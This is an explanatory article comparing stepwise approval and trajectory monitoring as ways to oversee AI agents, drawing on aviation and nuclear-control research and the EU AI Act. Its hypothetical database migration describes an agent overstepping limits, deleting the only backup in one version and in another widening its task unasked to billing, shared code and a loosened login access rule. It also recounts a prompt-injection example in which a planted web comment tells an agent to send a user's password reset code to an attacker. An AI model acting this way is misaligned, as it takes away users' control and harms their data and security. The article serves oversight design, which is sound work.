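# Human oversight of AI agents: approving each step versus monitoring the course of the work

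## What an overseer can check, and when

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on people's behalf through a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while they run, to reduce their risks sufficiently. According to the report, effective oversight requires an overseer with access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

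Much of the research on overseeing agents concerns software developers. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 31% of developers reported using agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which cites both figures and adds a survey of 203 users of coding agents, describes how agents change what developers need to check. Developers can read the code they receive before using it, but an agent also takes actions while producing that code, and those actions need checking too.

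### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent as running in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent's language model receives this goal and a description of the tools it may use, then asks to run a command that lists the tables in the old database. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output as text. The model's next request might be for a count of the rows in each table, so that it can later compare the copy with the original. The agent chooses each step after seeing the previous result, without a sequence written beforehand, and the whole move takes about 60 rounds.

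A step is one action by the agent, usually one tool call. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's steps and their results on one task. Overseers rarely see all of it. They see the trace, the record of the trajectory that the product shows them, which can range from every command with its full output to a single line reading "configured the new server".

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the agent's loop as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its internal state hₜ, its latest observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is partial because files and windows can change after the agent looks at them. The internal state carries forward the agent's understanding of the task so far, so a wrong assumption at step 10 can still affect its actions at step 50. Chen and colleagues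 observe that a mistake that would often remain text in a chat can delete a file or leak a secret in live software.

The model only proposes commands, and a layer of software called the harness controls what happens to them. In their review of the field, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They include approval gates, monitoring and checkpoints in the harness. The same model can therefore run under close oversight in one product and almost none in another.

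### Where a person can enter

Oversight can start before the run, when the user sets limits. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. For example, the user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The company with the database could give its agent passwords for only the old and new servers. The user can also ask for a plan. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which it lays out everything it intends to do, and the user edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts.

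Stepwise approval takes place during the run and requires a person to allow each step, or each step of a listed kind, before it happens. The harness holds the command, displays it and waits for the person's decision. A natural list would cover irreversible steps, such as sending an email or deleting data that has no copy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites the database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit as an example of how large errors in such steps can be.

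A person can also oversee an agent through trajectory monitoring, which means judging how the series of steps is developing while the agent keeps working. The overseer can step in by pausing, stopping or redirecting the agent while it is working, and each such act is called an interruption.

In practice, monitoring is patchy. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers using their own agents and then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The developers distinguished monitoring from what they called waiting, when the agent runs and nobody looks. "I read for a bit, then go do something else," said one, who stops the agent when something seems really off. Another watched YouTube. During these waits, the agent is only nominally under trajectory monitoring. Some developers direct a second or third agent while they wait, which raises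 the question of fan-out, the number of agents or robots one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting for attention.

A checkpoint is a point, set in advance, where the agent waits for a person to check the work so far. For the database, a sensible checkpoint would come after the agent has copied the records and before the company's website starts using the new server.

The last stage is review of the finished work, when the overseer reads the changes, runs tests and tries the result. One of the developers in the study by Park and colleagues valued this stage because a plan cannot state everything a person wants, and the agent's guesses about the rest show only in the result. Developers also seem to talk about review far more than about monitoring. In 30 online discussion threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring, though the number of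 forum passages is a poor measure of the time developers spend on each. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly divided their oversight among control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards.

### One task, two ways to go wrong

The database move can fail in two quite different ways.

In version A, the first forty steps go well. The agent backs up the records, converts them in place to the new server's format and starts to copy them across. At step 41 the disk fills up, and the agent deletes a folder that looks like leftover files but holds the only backup. The conversion has already overwritten the original records, so if it garbled any of them, nobody can recover them.

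In version B no step looks alarming. At step 22 the agent finds that the billing system reads from the same database, and edits its connection settings. At step 35 it updates a shared software library so billing will work with the new server. The update breaks the nightly sales report, so at step 44 the agent rewrites the report. At step 53 it loosens an access rule on the login service to let the new report run. Each of these steps has a decent reason, usually the step before it. By step 60 the database is on its new server, and the agent has also changed billing, sales reporting and the login service, none of which anyone had mentioned.

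Developers have encountered version B in practice. Park and colleagues collected forum posts in which one developer described checking finished work for anything outside the plan and counting it as a problem "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own." Another described "scope drift over long sessions," in which an agent builds on its own earlier assumptions. These posts show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

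What reaches the overseer differs a good deal with the point of entry:

| Where the person enters | Version A: the deleted backup | Version B: the widening task |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set before the run | A block on deleting files stops step 41. | Access to the two servers alone stops the agent at step 22. |
| Approval of the plan | The plan contains no deletion, because the full disk comes as a surprise. | The plan describes only the move. The overseer has nothing to object to yet, but gains a standard to compare the work with. |
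| Stepwise approval | The delete command is on the screen before it runs. | About 60 requests arrive one by one, each with a plausible reason. |
| Trajectory monitoring | The command appears as it runs. By the time the overseer has read it, the backup is gone. | The list of systems the agent has touched grows from step 22 onwards, with time left to interrupt. |
| Checkpoint after step 45 | The overseer can find that the backup is missing, too late to save it. | Changes to billing and the sales report are there to see, and the login service is still untouched. |
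| Review afterwards | The loss comes to light if somebody looks for the backup. | All the changes are there to see, and somebody has to untangle them. |

An overseer may not notice something even when it is on the screen. In version A, the approver sees the name of a folder and has to know or find out what the folder contains. In version B, the person watching has to remember the original task and compare each new change with it, or the growing list of changes will look like thorough work. Researchers who test overseers measure the catch rate, which is the share of bad steps or errors that the overseer detects and blocks.

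Version B also shows why the place where a problem appears can be a bad guide to its source. Chen and colleagues distinguish the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where somebody or something introduced the condition for it. If the loosened access rule lets a stranger in next month, the company will start by examining step 53, but the condition for that failure goes back to step 22, or further, to whoever gave the agent a password for the billing system.

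### One step or the series, waiting or not

Stepwise approval and trajectory monitoring differ in both what the overseer judges and whether the agent waits for the answer. Under stepwise approval, the agent waits while a person judges a single step, whereas under trajectory monitoring it carries on while a person judges the series of steps as a whole.

What an overseer checks can vary independently of when they check it. At a checkpoint, the agent waits, as it does under stepwise approval, but the overseer judges everything done so far. A company could also have an alarm sound whenever its agent runs a delete command, without holding the command back. The overseer would then judge single steps, but could only limit what follows because the steps would already have been taken.

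An agent that waits for approval does nothing until the overseer responds. If the overseer goes to lunch while the agent is moving a database, the database stays half moved until the overseer returns. When the agent does not wait, the overseer's silence counts as consent, and the company could lose its sales report during the same lunch. Interrupting an agent of the second kind makes it wait, since a paused agent does nothing more until somebody tells it to.

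Lawyers and policy writers often use the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" instead. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg uses the first for human approval of an AI system's output and the second for monitoring its decision processes with the option to intervene. The terms distinguish fairly well between systems that wait for a person and systems that don't. They are vaguer about what the person judges, because an "output" might be one command or a finished migration.

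### Supervisory control, consent and exception

People supervised mostly automatic machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely directed vehicles that search the sea floor and recover objects with mechanical arms. They focused on supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors an automated system that does the moment-to-moment work. A computer on the vehicle might carry out a short routine, such as unscrewing a nut, while the operator watches on a display, ready to change the instructions or take over the arm.

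The idea soon spread to power plants and aircraft. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described operators who set the starting conditions, monitor, and occasionally adjust, while a computer senses and acts on the process directly. They compared the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff, a description that fits today's agents better than it fitted most machines of 1984.

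Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Park and colleagues built on these stages and found that coding agents had rearranged them. Earlier operators decided what to do and then translated it into commands the machine could execute. A developer using a coding agent writes a plan in ordinary language and the agent acts on it directly, so planning and the first round of teaching merge. The agent also has more latitude in how to reach the goal. An autopilot told to hold an altitude won't start a different task along the way, but the agent in version B more or less does.

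Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the machine proceeds unless somebody stops it. For example, a flight management system can fly an entire route by itself, with the pilots stepping in if air traffic control wants a different path.

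Management by exception corresponds closely to trajectory monitoring. Management by consent is a looser match for stepwise approval, because Billings had the machine ask only before each new phase of flight and before certain critical procedures. A pilot would answer a handful of requests, which is closer to using checkpoints, or approving a short list of dangerous steps, than to approving all 60 commands in a database move. Billings worried that consent might become perfunctory even with so few requests, and he called for research into how to prevent this. He also worried that pilots with little to do under management by exception would become disengaged from the flight.

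### Four positions

Proposals for overseeing agents fall into four broad groups. In the first, a person approves each consequential step before it runs. In the second, the agent works while a person watches the course of the work and interrupts when it goes wrong. In the third, people check the plan, a few checkpoints and the result, but not the steps in between. In the fourth, software checks the steps and people decide the cases it escalates to them.

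## The case for approving each consequential step

The main argument for stepwise approval is that a person decides before the step has any effect, and so can stop a mistaken email before it goes out. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people should review consequential, hard-to-reverse changes before they happen, because consent given after a payment or message has gone out comes too late.

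Because the agent waits for approval, the approver need not be quick. In version A of the database move, where somebody monitoring the agent would react too late, an approver can open the folder, ask a colleague, or go home and answer in the morning. Delaying an answer is safe as long as the harness treats silence as a refusal, but designers do not always build it that way. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's catalogue of agents on the market, reports that OpenAI's agent could in some cases continue after asking the user for feedback and getting none. Waiting can also cause problems when circumstances change in the meantime, for instance when an airline holds a fare for only an hour.

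An approval also leaves a record of who authorised what. A log of the agent's steps shows that the agent deleted the backup folder at step 41, and a log of approvals also shows that someone in operations accepted that exact command at ten past three. The record can be unfair to that person, since a click proves very little about what they understood. Shi and DiFranzo make the related point that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control when the evidence they see is wrong.

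The remaining argument is that users have a claim to decide what happens to their money, data and messages, even where the agent would have decided just as well. This would hold even if people were poor at catching errors. A request to organise a dinner is not consent to every email the agent might send along the way. The claim matters most when an agent reads text written by strangers. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a user who wants a restaurant for a group dinner and has the agent check their calendar and recent emails. While searching, the agent meets a comment, planted by an attacker, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website. A prompt before the sending would let the user refuse something they never asked for. OpenAI applies the same principle to tools that websites offer to ChatGPT. Under the rules in its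 *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions for the user.

The user cannot consent on behalf of other people whom the agent's actions affect, though. In an example from Shi and DiFranzo, an agent that changes a booking may cancel another passenger's trip.

### What triggers a prompt and what the buttons do

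When the model requests a step, the harness checks it against a set of rules, then runs it, refuses it or holds it for a person. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, for example, lists four settings for apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as email or file storage. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from the app or changes anything in it. "Allow read actions" removes the prompts for reading. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets through changes that software classes as minor, and "Allow all actions" removes the prompts for everything the app supports. OpenAI offers this last setting only for some individual apps and accounts, not in its standard account-wide menu.

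OpenAI's criteria for review cover actions that are hard to reverse, that could reveal private data, or that have effects in some other service. The examples include sending a message, making a purchase, changing who has access to something, and creating, editing or deleting a file. This list is broad, and because a coding agent edits files constantly, its user would be approving nearly every step if each edit required approval.

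The prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. For an email, a card with the recipient and the full text gives the user nearly everything they need. A delete command gives them much less information. In version A, a useful card would add that the agent wrote the folder at the start of the job and that the harness can find no second copy.

"Deny" stops the requested action but doesn't necessarily end the task, since an agent can take the refusal as its latest observation and look for another way to make room on the disk. "Allow once" covers the action on the card. The card may also offer to allow future low-risk actions on the same account, or offer "Always allow", which ends the repeated prompts for supported actions there. A user who chooses "Always allow" consents to actions nobody has proposed yet, and loses much of the value of approval. OpenAI therefore doesn't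 offer it to members of employer-managed workspaces, or to anyone for actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT refuses some sensitive requests outright, without showing a card.

The person who sets an agent's approval rules may not be the person whose data is at stake. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agents that companies build and share inside ChatGPT need human approval by default for actions that change something, but the agent's author can change that default.

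OpenAI's earlier agents combined prompts with something closer to enforced monitoring. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for a browser agent, justified confirmation prompts before critical actions partly by the risk of mistakes that are hard to reverse. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator, asked for confirmation of high-impact actions and also had a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, had a similar feature. Cult of Mac quoted the company's promise that the agent would pause on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. In this design, the agent waits until the user is present and then proceeds without asking about each step. This gives monitoring one of the main advantages of approval, because the agent doesn't act while the user is away.

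OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. Its help pages list ChatGPT agent as unavailable and include an article on the retirement of Atlas. Web tasks have moved to a "cloud browser" inside ChatGPT Work. Its default setting, "Always ask", makes the agent check with the user before it uses a website, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Permission to use a site is less specific than permission to make a particular payment on it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users to review sensitive steps themselves and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site.

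Outsiders can seldom tell in advance where an agent will stop and ask. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described records of the agent's actions, but only six clearly described where the stopping points were. They measured what developers publish, so some of these systems may have more stopping points than the documents describe.

### Every step, or the steps that nobody can undo

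The strong version of this position requires approval of every step. One argument for it is that no list of dangerous actions is complete. Another is that a person who has approved the first forty steps of the database move knows, at step 41, where the backup is. But the move would require about 60 approvals, nearly all for harmless commands. At half a minute each, they would take half an hour of somebody's attention, spread over the whole run. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. An approver who has stopped reading by step 20 may not know where the backup is at step 41.

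A more defensible version of step-by-step approval requires it only for steps that nobody can undo and steps that reach other people or outside systems. If an agent is moving a company's database to a new server, these might be overwriting the original records, deleting files, and pointing the company's website at the new server. The approver then has only three or four requests to answer and has time to think about each.

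Version A shows why this smaller set of approvals is hard to replace. Of the other points where a person can intervene, only a ban on deleting saves the backup. But the disk is still full, so the agent has to stop and ask somebody what to do, which amounts to an approval with a less helpful prompt. The best substitute is a second backup that the agent has no password for, which would make the deletion only a nuisance. But somebody has to think of it before the run, and a backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked customer list. Software could check the command before it runs, but it would need the information that the folder holds the only backup, which is the fact the agent got wrong.

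Drawing up the list takes care, because whether a step can be undone depends on what has already happened. When the agent converted the records in place, the change was reversible because a backup existed. The deletion at step 41 removed the backup and made the conversion permanent too. A rule based only on the type of command will therefore sometimes misclassify a step. For example, a rule that flags delete commands would catch step 41 as described but miss the same deletion inside a cleanup script that the agent had written earlier and now ran by name.

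The shorter list helps less in version B. Step 53 loosens an access rule on the login service, which is a change to security settings, so it would probably trigger an approval prompt. But the approver would see only one access rule and a sensible reason for changing it, after the agent had already altered billing and the sales report.

### What pilots missed in what they approved

Aviation researchers studied this arrangement, which Billings called management by consent, long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation for *Automation management strategies* (2000). The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task mattered little. They had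 reason to want a say, since 78.2% of them reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

People other than pilots express similar feelings. In a drone experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, some participants disliked a mode in which the drone chose what to do and they could only veto it. One wrote that they would "rather confirm first before the drone does." Comments like this support the argument for approval based on the user's right to decide, but they aren't evidence that the person confirming will notice a mistake.

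In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents during which air traffic control sent clearances (permissions to follow a given route or altitude). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilots should have noticed before consenting. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

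Pilots' performance depended heavily on the kind of conflict. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way. Pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than expected.

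*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, on the assumption that a new runway means a new approach. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they don't think to look for it. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to this difficulty in knowing what to expect, combined with poor feedback from the system.

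The deletion in version A is similar. The approver agrees with the goal of freeing disk space, but the problem is what else the command does. A prompt that prominently shows the agent's stated purpose but omits the folder's contents would make it easy to repeat the pilots' mistake.

People can miss an error even when the information that reveals it is on the screen. Olson reports a 1999 simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the decisive information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In the same study, pilots with a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some began to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working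 properly. Experience helped unevenly. Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect the automation's errors. Olson suggests that they had forgotten parts of their training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they trusted air traffic control highly, and also when they had little trust in the automation. Telling approvers to be suspicious of the machine may therefore help less than giving them a clear idea of what it should do next.

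These results are a reason not to be too confident in approval, but they apply only partly to AI agents. Time pressure was one of the things that hurt the pilots' performance most, because a descending aircraft cannot wait. Work on a database can usually wait an hour, so a person approving an agent's step can have the time the pilots lacked, unless their employer rushes them or they are impatient. The catch rates that researchers have since measured on software agents are a better guide to how people use that time.

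### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but leaves its form largely open, although some people take it to settle the matter in favour of approval. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor its operation, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

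None of this creates a general duty to approve each step. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read it as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. A provider could try to meet Article 14 with good monitoring and a reliable stop button. That would be difficult for irreversible steps, since nobody can override or reverse the deletion of the only copy once it has happened. The requirement that oversight match the risk gives a fairly strong legal argument for approval of those steps in high-risk systems, though the article does not prescribe it.

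Many agents fall outside Article 14. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent is mainly subject to transparency requirements. The company moving its database would probably have no duty under Article 14 to oversee its agent.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already binds a given recruitment agent depends on the outcome of that proposal.

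Article 14 does require explicit approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. It matters that they check separately. Airlines also have a second crew member confirm what the first enters into the automation, but in research Olson cites, the second person caught relatively few errors because both pilots understood the situation in much the same way.

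## The case for watching the course of the work and stepping in

When the agent asks to loosen an access rule at step 53 of version B, the changes that led to the request have scrolled off the approver's screen. Supporters of trajectory monitoring argue that a person who had followed the work from the start would understand the request better, and might well have intervened before the agent made it.

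Proponents of monitoring start from the fact that human attention is limited. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, raises the same concern as Shi and DiFranzo about constant approval requests. It proposes letting agents do routine work without asking, as long as they stay within limits declared in advance. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) lists what changes when software pursues goals instead of executing a fixed program, including a shift in oversight from commands to "attention allocation".

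Most steps are also harmless. Approving all 60 would take half an hour, and only two minutes of that would go to the four worrying steps in version B. Reviewing the record for a minute after every ten steps would take six minutes and leave 24 for anything that seemed odd. But the time saved wouldn't help if a one-minute review missed the odd things.

Advocates of monitoring also argue that whether a step is safe depends on the steps around it. An agent may have good reason to read a customer list or to post a question on a public forum, but if it does one and then the other, it may have leaked the list. Context can also show that an alarming step is harmless, such as deleting a table after copying it and checking the copy against the original. To take this context into account, an approver has to reconstruct the history at every prompt, and is then already monitoring the course of the work,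 but with repeated interruptions.

If this is right, overseers should monitor the work as a whole lightly and save their effort for when it departs from what they expected. Zhu and Cai draw a similar lesson from existing systems, where people seem to contribute most at anomalies and decision points. They caution that these examples don't establish how unusual something should be before a person looks into it, especially when that person is running many agents.

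Monitoring relies on the overseer noticing when the work departs from what they expected, but someone who starts an agent and then watches YouTube has very few expectations. Monitoring also does little about irreversible steps, because a person who hears of one afterwards has, as Zhu and Cai put it, a notification and no control.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic made this case in a February 2026 study of how people use its agents, partly reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* quotes the company as saying that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* summarizes Anthropic's view that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving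 safety. Anthropic wants policymakers to ensure that people can intervene instead. Its argument relies partly on its usage data, in which experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more often.

Anthropic sells agents, and customers will pay more for an agent that seldom waits for them. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic's coding agent asks for approval of each action by default, so the company is opposing a mandate for its own product's default.

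A rule based on the ability to intervene would be harder to enforce than a rule based on approvals. An inspector can count approvals. To establish whether someone could have intervened, the inspector would have to check whether that person was at the screen, understood the task, could see what the agent was changing and had a working stop button. A company could comply on paper by installing a stop button without having anyone ready to use it.

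### How operators watch a reactor

Nuclear plant operators have worked this way for decades. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) describes a Canadian control room where four operators, each with support staff, run four reactors from one large open space. Each operator can see the panels and alarms of the other three units. Kluge repeats a saying that the job is 99% boredom and 1% sheer terror, but considers it a little overstated.

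Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, observed and interviewed operators during normal running at two Canadian plants. One plant had an older control room with hard-wired instruments, and the other had a newer, slightly more computerised one. In the next phase, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a computer-based control room. Vicente, Mumaw and Roth then combined the material from all three plants in *Operator monitoring in a complex dynamic work environment* (2004), which covers 38 operators and roughly 288 hours.

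Mumaw and colleagues found that the difficulty of monitoring in normal conditions was picking out the changes that mattered from a noisy background. Such monitoring had commonly been assumed to resemble a vigilance task, in which a person waits for a faint signal against a quiet background. Su and Yurcik (2005), in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*, summarise why the background was noisy. Some component or instrument was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair. An alarm could sound the same for a failed component as for one that a technician had taken apart. Operators could spend an inordinate amount of time sorting meaningful alarms from the rest.

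Operators therefore had to work out what "normal" meant that day. They talked to the previous shift, read the logs and the binders that recorded longer-term problems, and walked through the plant. During the shift they phoned or spoke to colleagues working among the equipment. This helped them tell whether a low reading indicated a new problem or resulted from a repair they already knew about.

Operators also looked for information, choosing which of the control room's hundreds of indicators to read based on what they knew about the plant and what they thought might happen next. This knowledge-driven monitoring is central to the 2004 model, in which operators rely on it far more than on reacting to changes. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth concludes that the work is better understood as problem-solving than as vigilance.

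Operators also altered the control room, which Roth calls "finishing the design". *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides from a course on supervisory control, gives examples. Operators cleared or disabled alarms to reduce the noise, and compared their readings with those of other reactors. They moved set points, the values at which an alarm sounds, to get an earlier warning. They left doors open and put up sticky notes as reminders. An operator filling a tank could also use an alarm in a way its designers never intended, by setting it just below the desired level and attending to other things until it sounds.

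*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a paper from the same research programme, reports that operators regulated their workload to stay within what they could handle, which was part of their skill. A developer who starts a third agent while two are running does the opposite by adding to the work they have to monitor.

The computer-based control room made some of this harder. Its operators used much the same strategies as operators at the older plants, but they had to carry them out differently and know more about the interface. Operators in the hard-wired rooms had to add information to what the designers had provided, whereas those in the computer-based room had so many displays available that they had to narrow them down. Kluge calls the danger a keyhole effect, in which an operator who can call up as many as thousands of displays loses the overview. The trace of an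 AI agent has the same problem, because every command and its output may be available but can only be viewed one screenful at a time.

These studies show how experienced people monitor when the stakes are high, but not how many faults the operators would have caught or whether those who used more of these strategies caught more. Some of the strategies are also risky, because an operator who disables a nuisance alarm will miss it when it signals a real fault. Reactor operators are trained and licensed, and they watch the same machine for years. An agent might move a database one day and write a tax form the next, so its overseer has less chance to learn what normal looks like.

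### The shape of an agent's work

An agent's trace is noisy too. Commands fail and the agent tries again, some warnings need no action, and a run full of errors may end well. An overseer who reacts to every error or warning will soon stop reacting. But the overseer can judge how the work is going from several features of the trajectory, which might be called its shape, without having to judge any single command.

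| Feature | What the overseer looks at | What may be wrong | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Time, steps and money used, compared with the estimate | The agent is stuck, or is rushing ahead without checking its results | A large table takes a long time to copy |
| Repetition | The same command, or nearly the same, over and over | The agent isn't learning from the error message | The network failed for a minute |
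| Backtracking | The agent undoes or rewrites its own earlier work | An early assumption was false | Ordinary debugging |
| Scope | The kinds of change the agent makes, compared with those the task needs | The task is growing | The request left out something necessary |
| Resources touched | The systems, files, accounts and passwords the agent has used | The agent has reached something that belongs to other people | Two systems share a component |
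| Distance from the plan | How many links of reasoning separate the current step from the request | The agent is solving problems that it created | The plan was too thin to cover the work |

Software can calculate some of these features. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that converts a coding agent's trajectory into a graph, with a point for each distinct action and arrows showing the order in which the agent took them. If the agent returns to an earlier action, the arrows form a loop. A second representation reduces the commands to a sequence of problem-solving phases, which shows when an agent that should be testing its work has gone back to exploring the code. Cost is simpler to track, and *Agent-Native Applications* includes accumulating cost and unusual behaviour among the reasons for software to call in a person.

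No feature can serve as an alarm by itself, for the reasons in the last column of the table. A feature matters when it differs from what the overseer expected of this task at this stage. Backtracking in the first ten steps of a database move probably means the agent is finding its way around, but backtracking after the copy is complete is worth asking about. The overseer can make these differences easier to notice by writing down a rough expectation before the run. For the database move, that might be two servers, about 60 steps, most of the time spent on copying, and no changes to any program's code.

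With that note beside the screen, an overseer of version B sees the agent work only on the two servers through step 21. At step 22 it edits the billing system's connection settings, which adds a third system to the list. The edit makes sense because a program that reads from the database needs the new address. Many overseers would let it pass, or ask whether the billing team knows.

Step 35 is a bigger departure because the agent changes the code of a shared library. The overseer expected no code changes, and any program that uses the library may now behave differently. The edit is also one link further from the request, since the agent made it to support the change to billing. The agent then changes the sales report at step 44 and the login service at step 53, each time to deal with a result of the previous change. By then four links separate its work from anything the company asked for,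 and it has changed four things outside the two servers.

An overseer who watches only pace, repetition and backtracking for signs of struggle would see nothing wrong, because the agent works steadily and solves each problem at the first attempt. A little backtracking would have been a good sign, because at step 44 the agent could have made the task smaller again by restoring the old library and looking for another way to connect billing.

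The overseer has to choose when to interrupt. Interrupting at step 22 takes little effort but may well be unnecessary. At step 35 the evidence is better and there are only two changes to reverse. An overseer who waits to be certain will probably not interrupt until step 53, when there are four sets of changes to untangle. One who interrupts whenever a new system appears will stop many sound runs and lose some of the time that monitoring was supposed to save. The pattern of steps suggests where to look, but experiments are needed to show whether people notice that pattern in a real trace.

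### What happens to people who only watch

The main objection to monitoring predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves its operator with two tasks, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and makes the operator worse at both.

Bainbridge, citing research on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm is the obvious remedy, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice and a person needs time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An overseer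 called in by an alarm when an agent runs into trouble at step 53 has not had that time to prepare.

The alarm may also come with more information than anyone can use. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could change 500 warning indicators in the first minute and more than 800 in the first two.

Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip under conditions that ranged from deciding alone, through approving or being able to veto an expert system's choice, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with automation had lower situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on, and decided more slowly after the failure. The loss of awareness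 was greatest under full automation and smaller at the intermediate levels.

The participants still knew the basic data but had lost some of their understanding of what it meant for their goals. In version B, an overseer with the same problem could name every system the agent had touched but would not have noticed that the task had changed.

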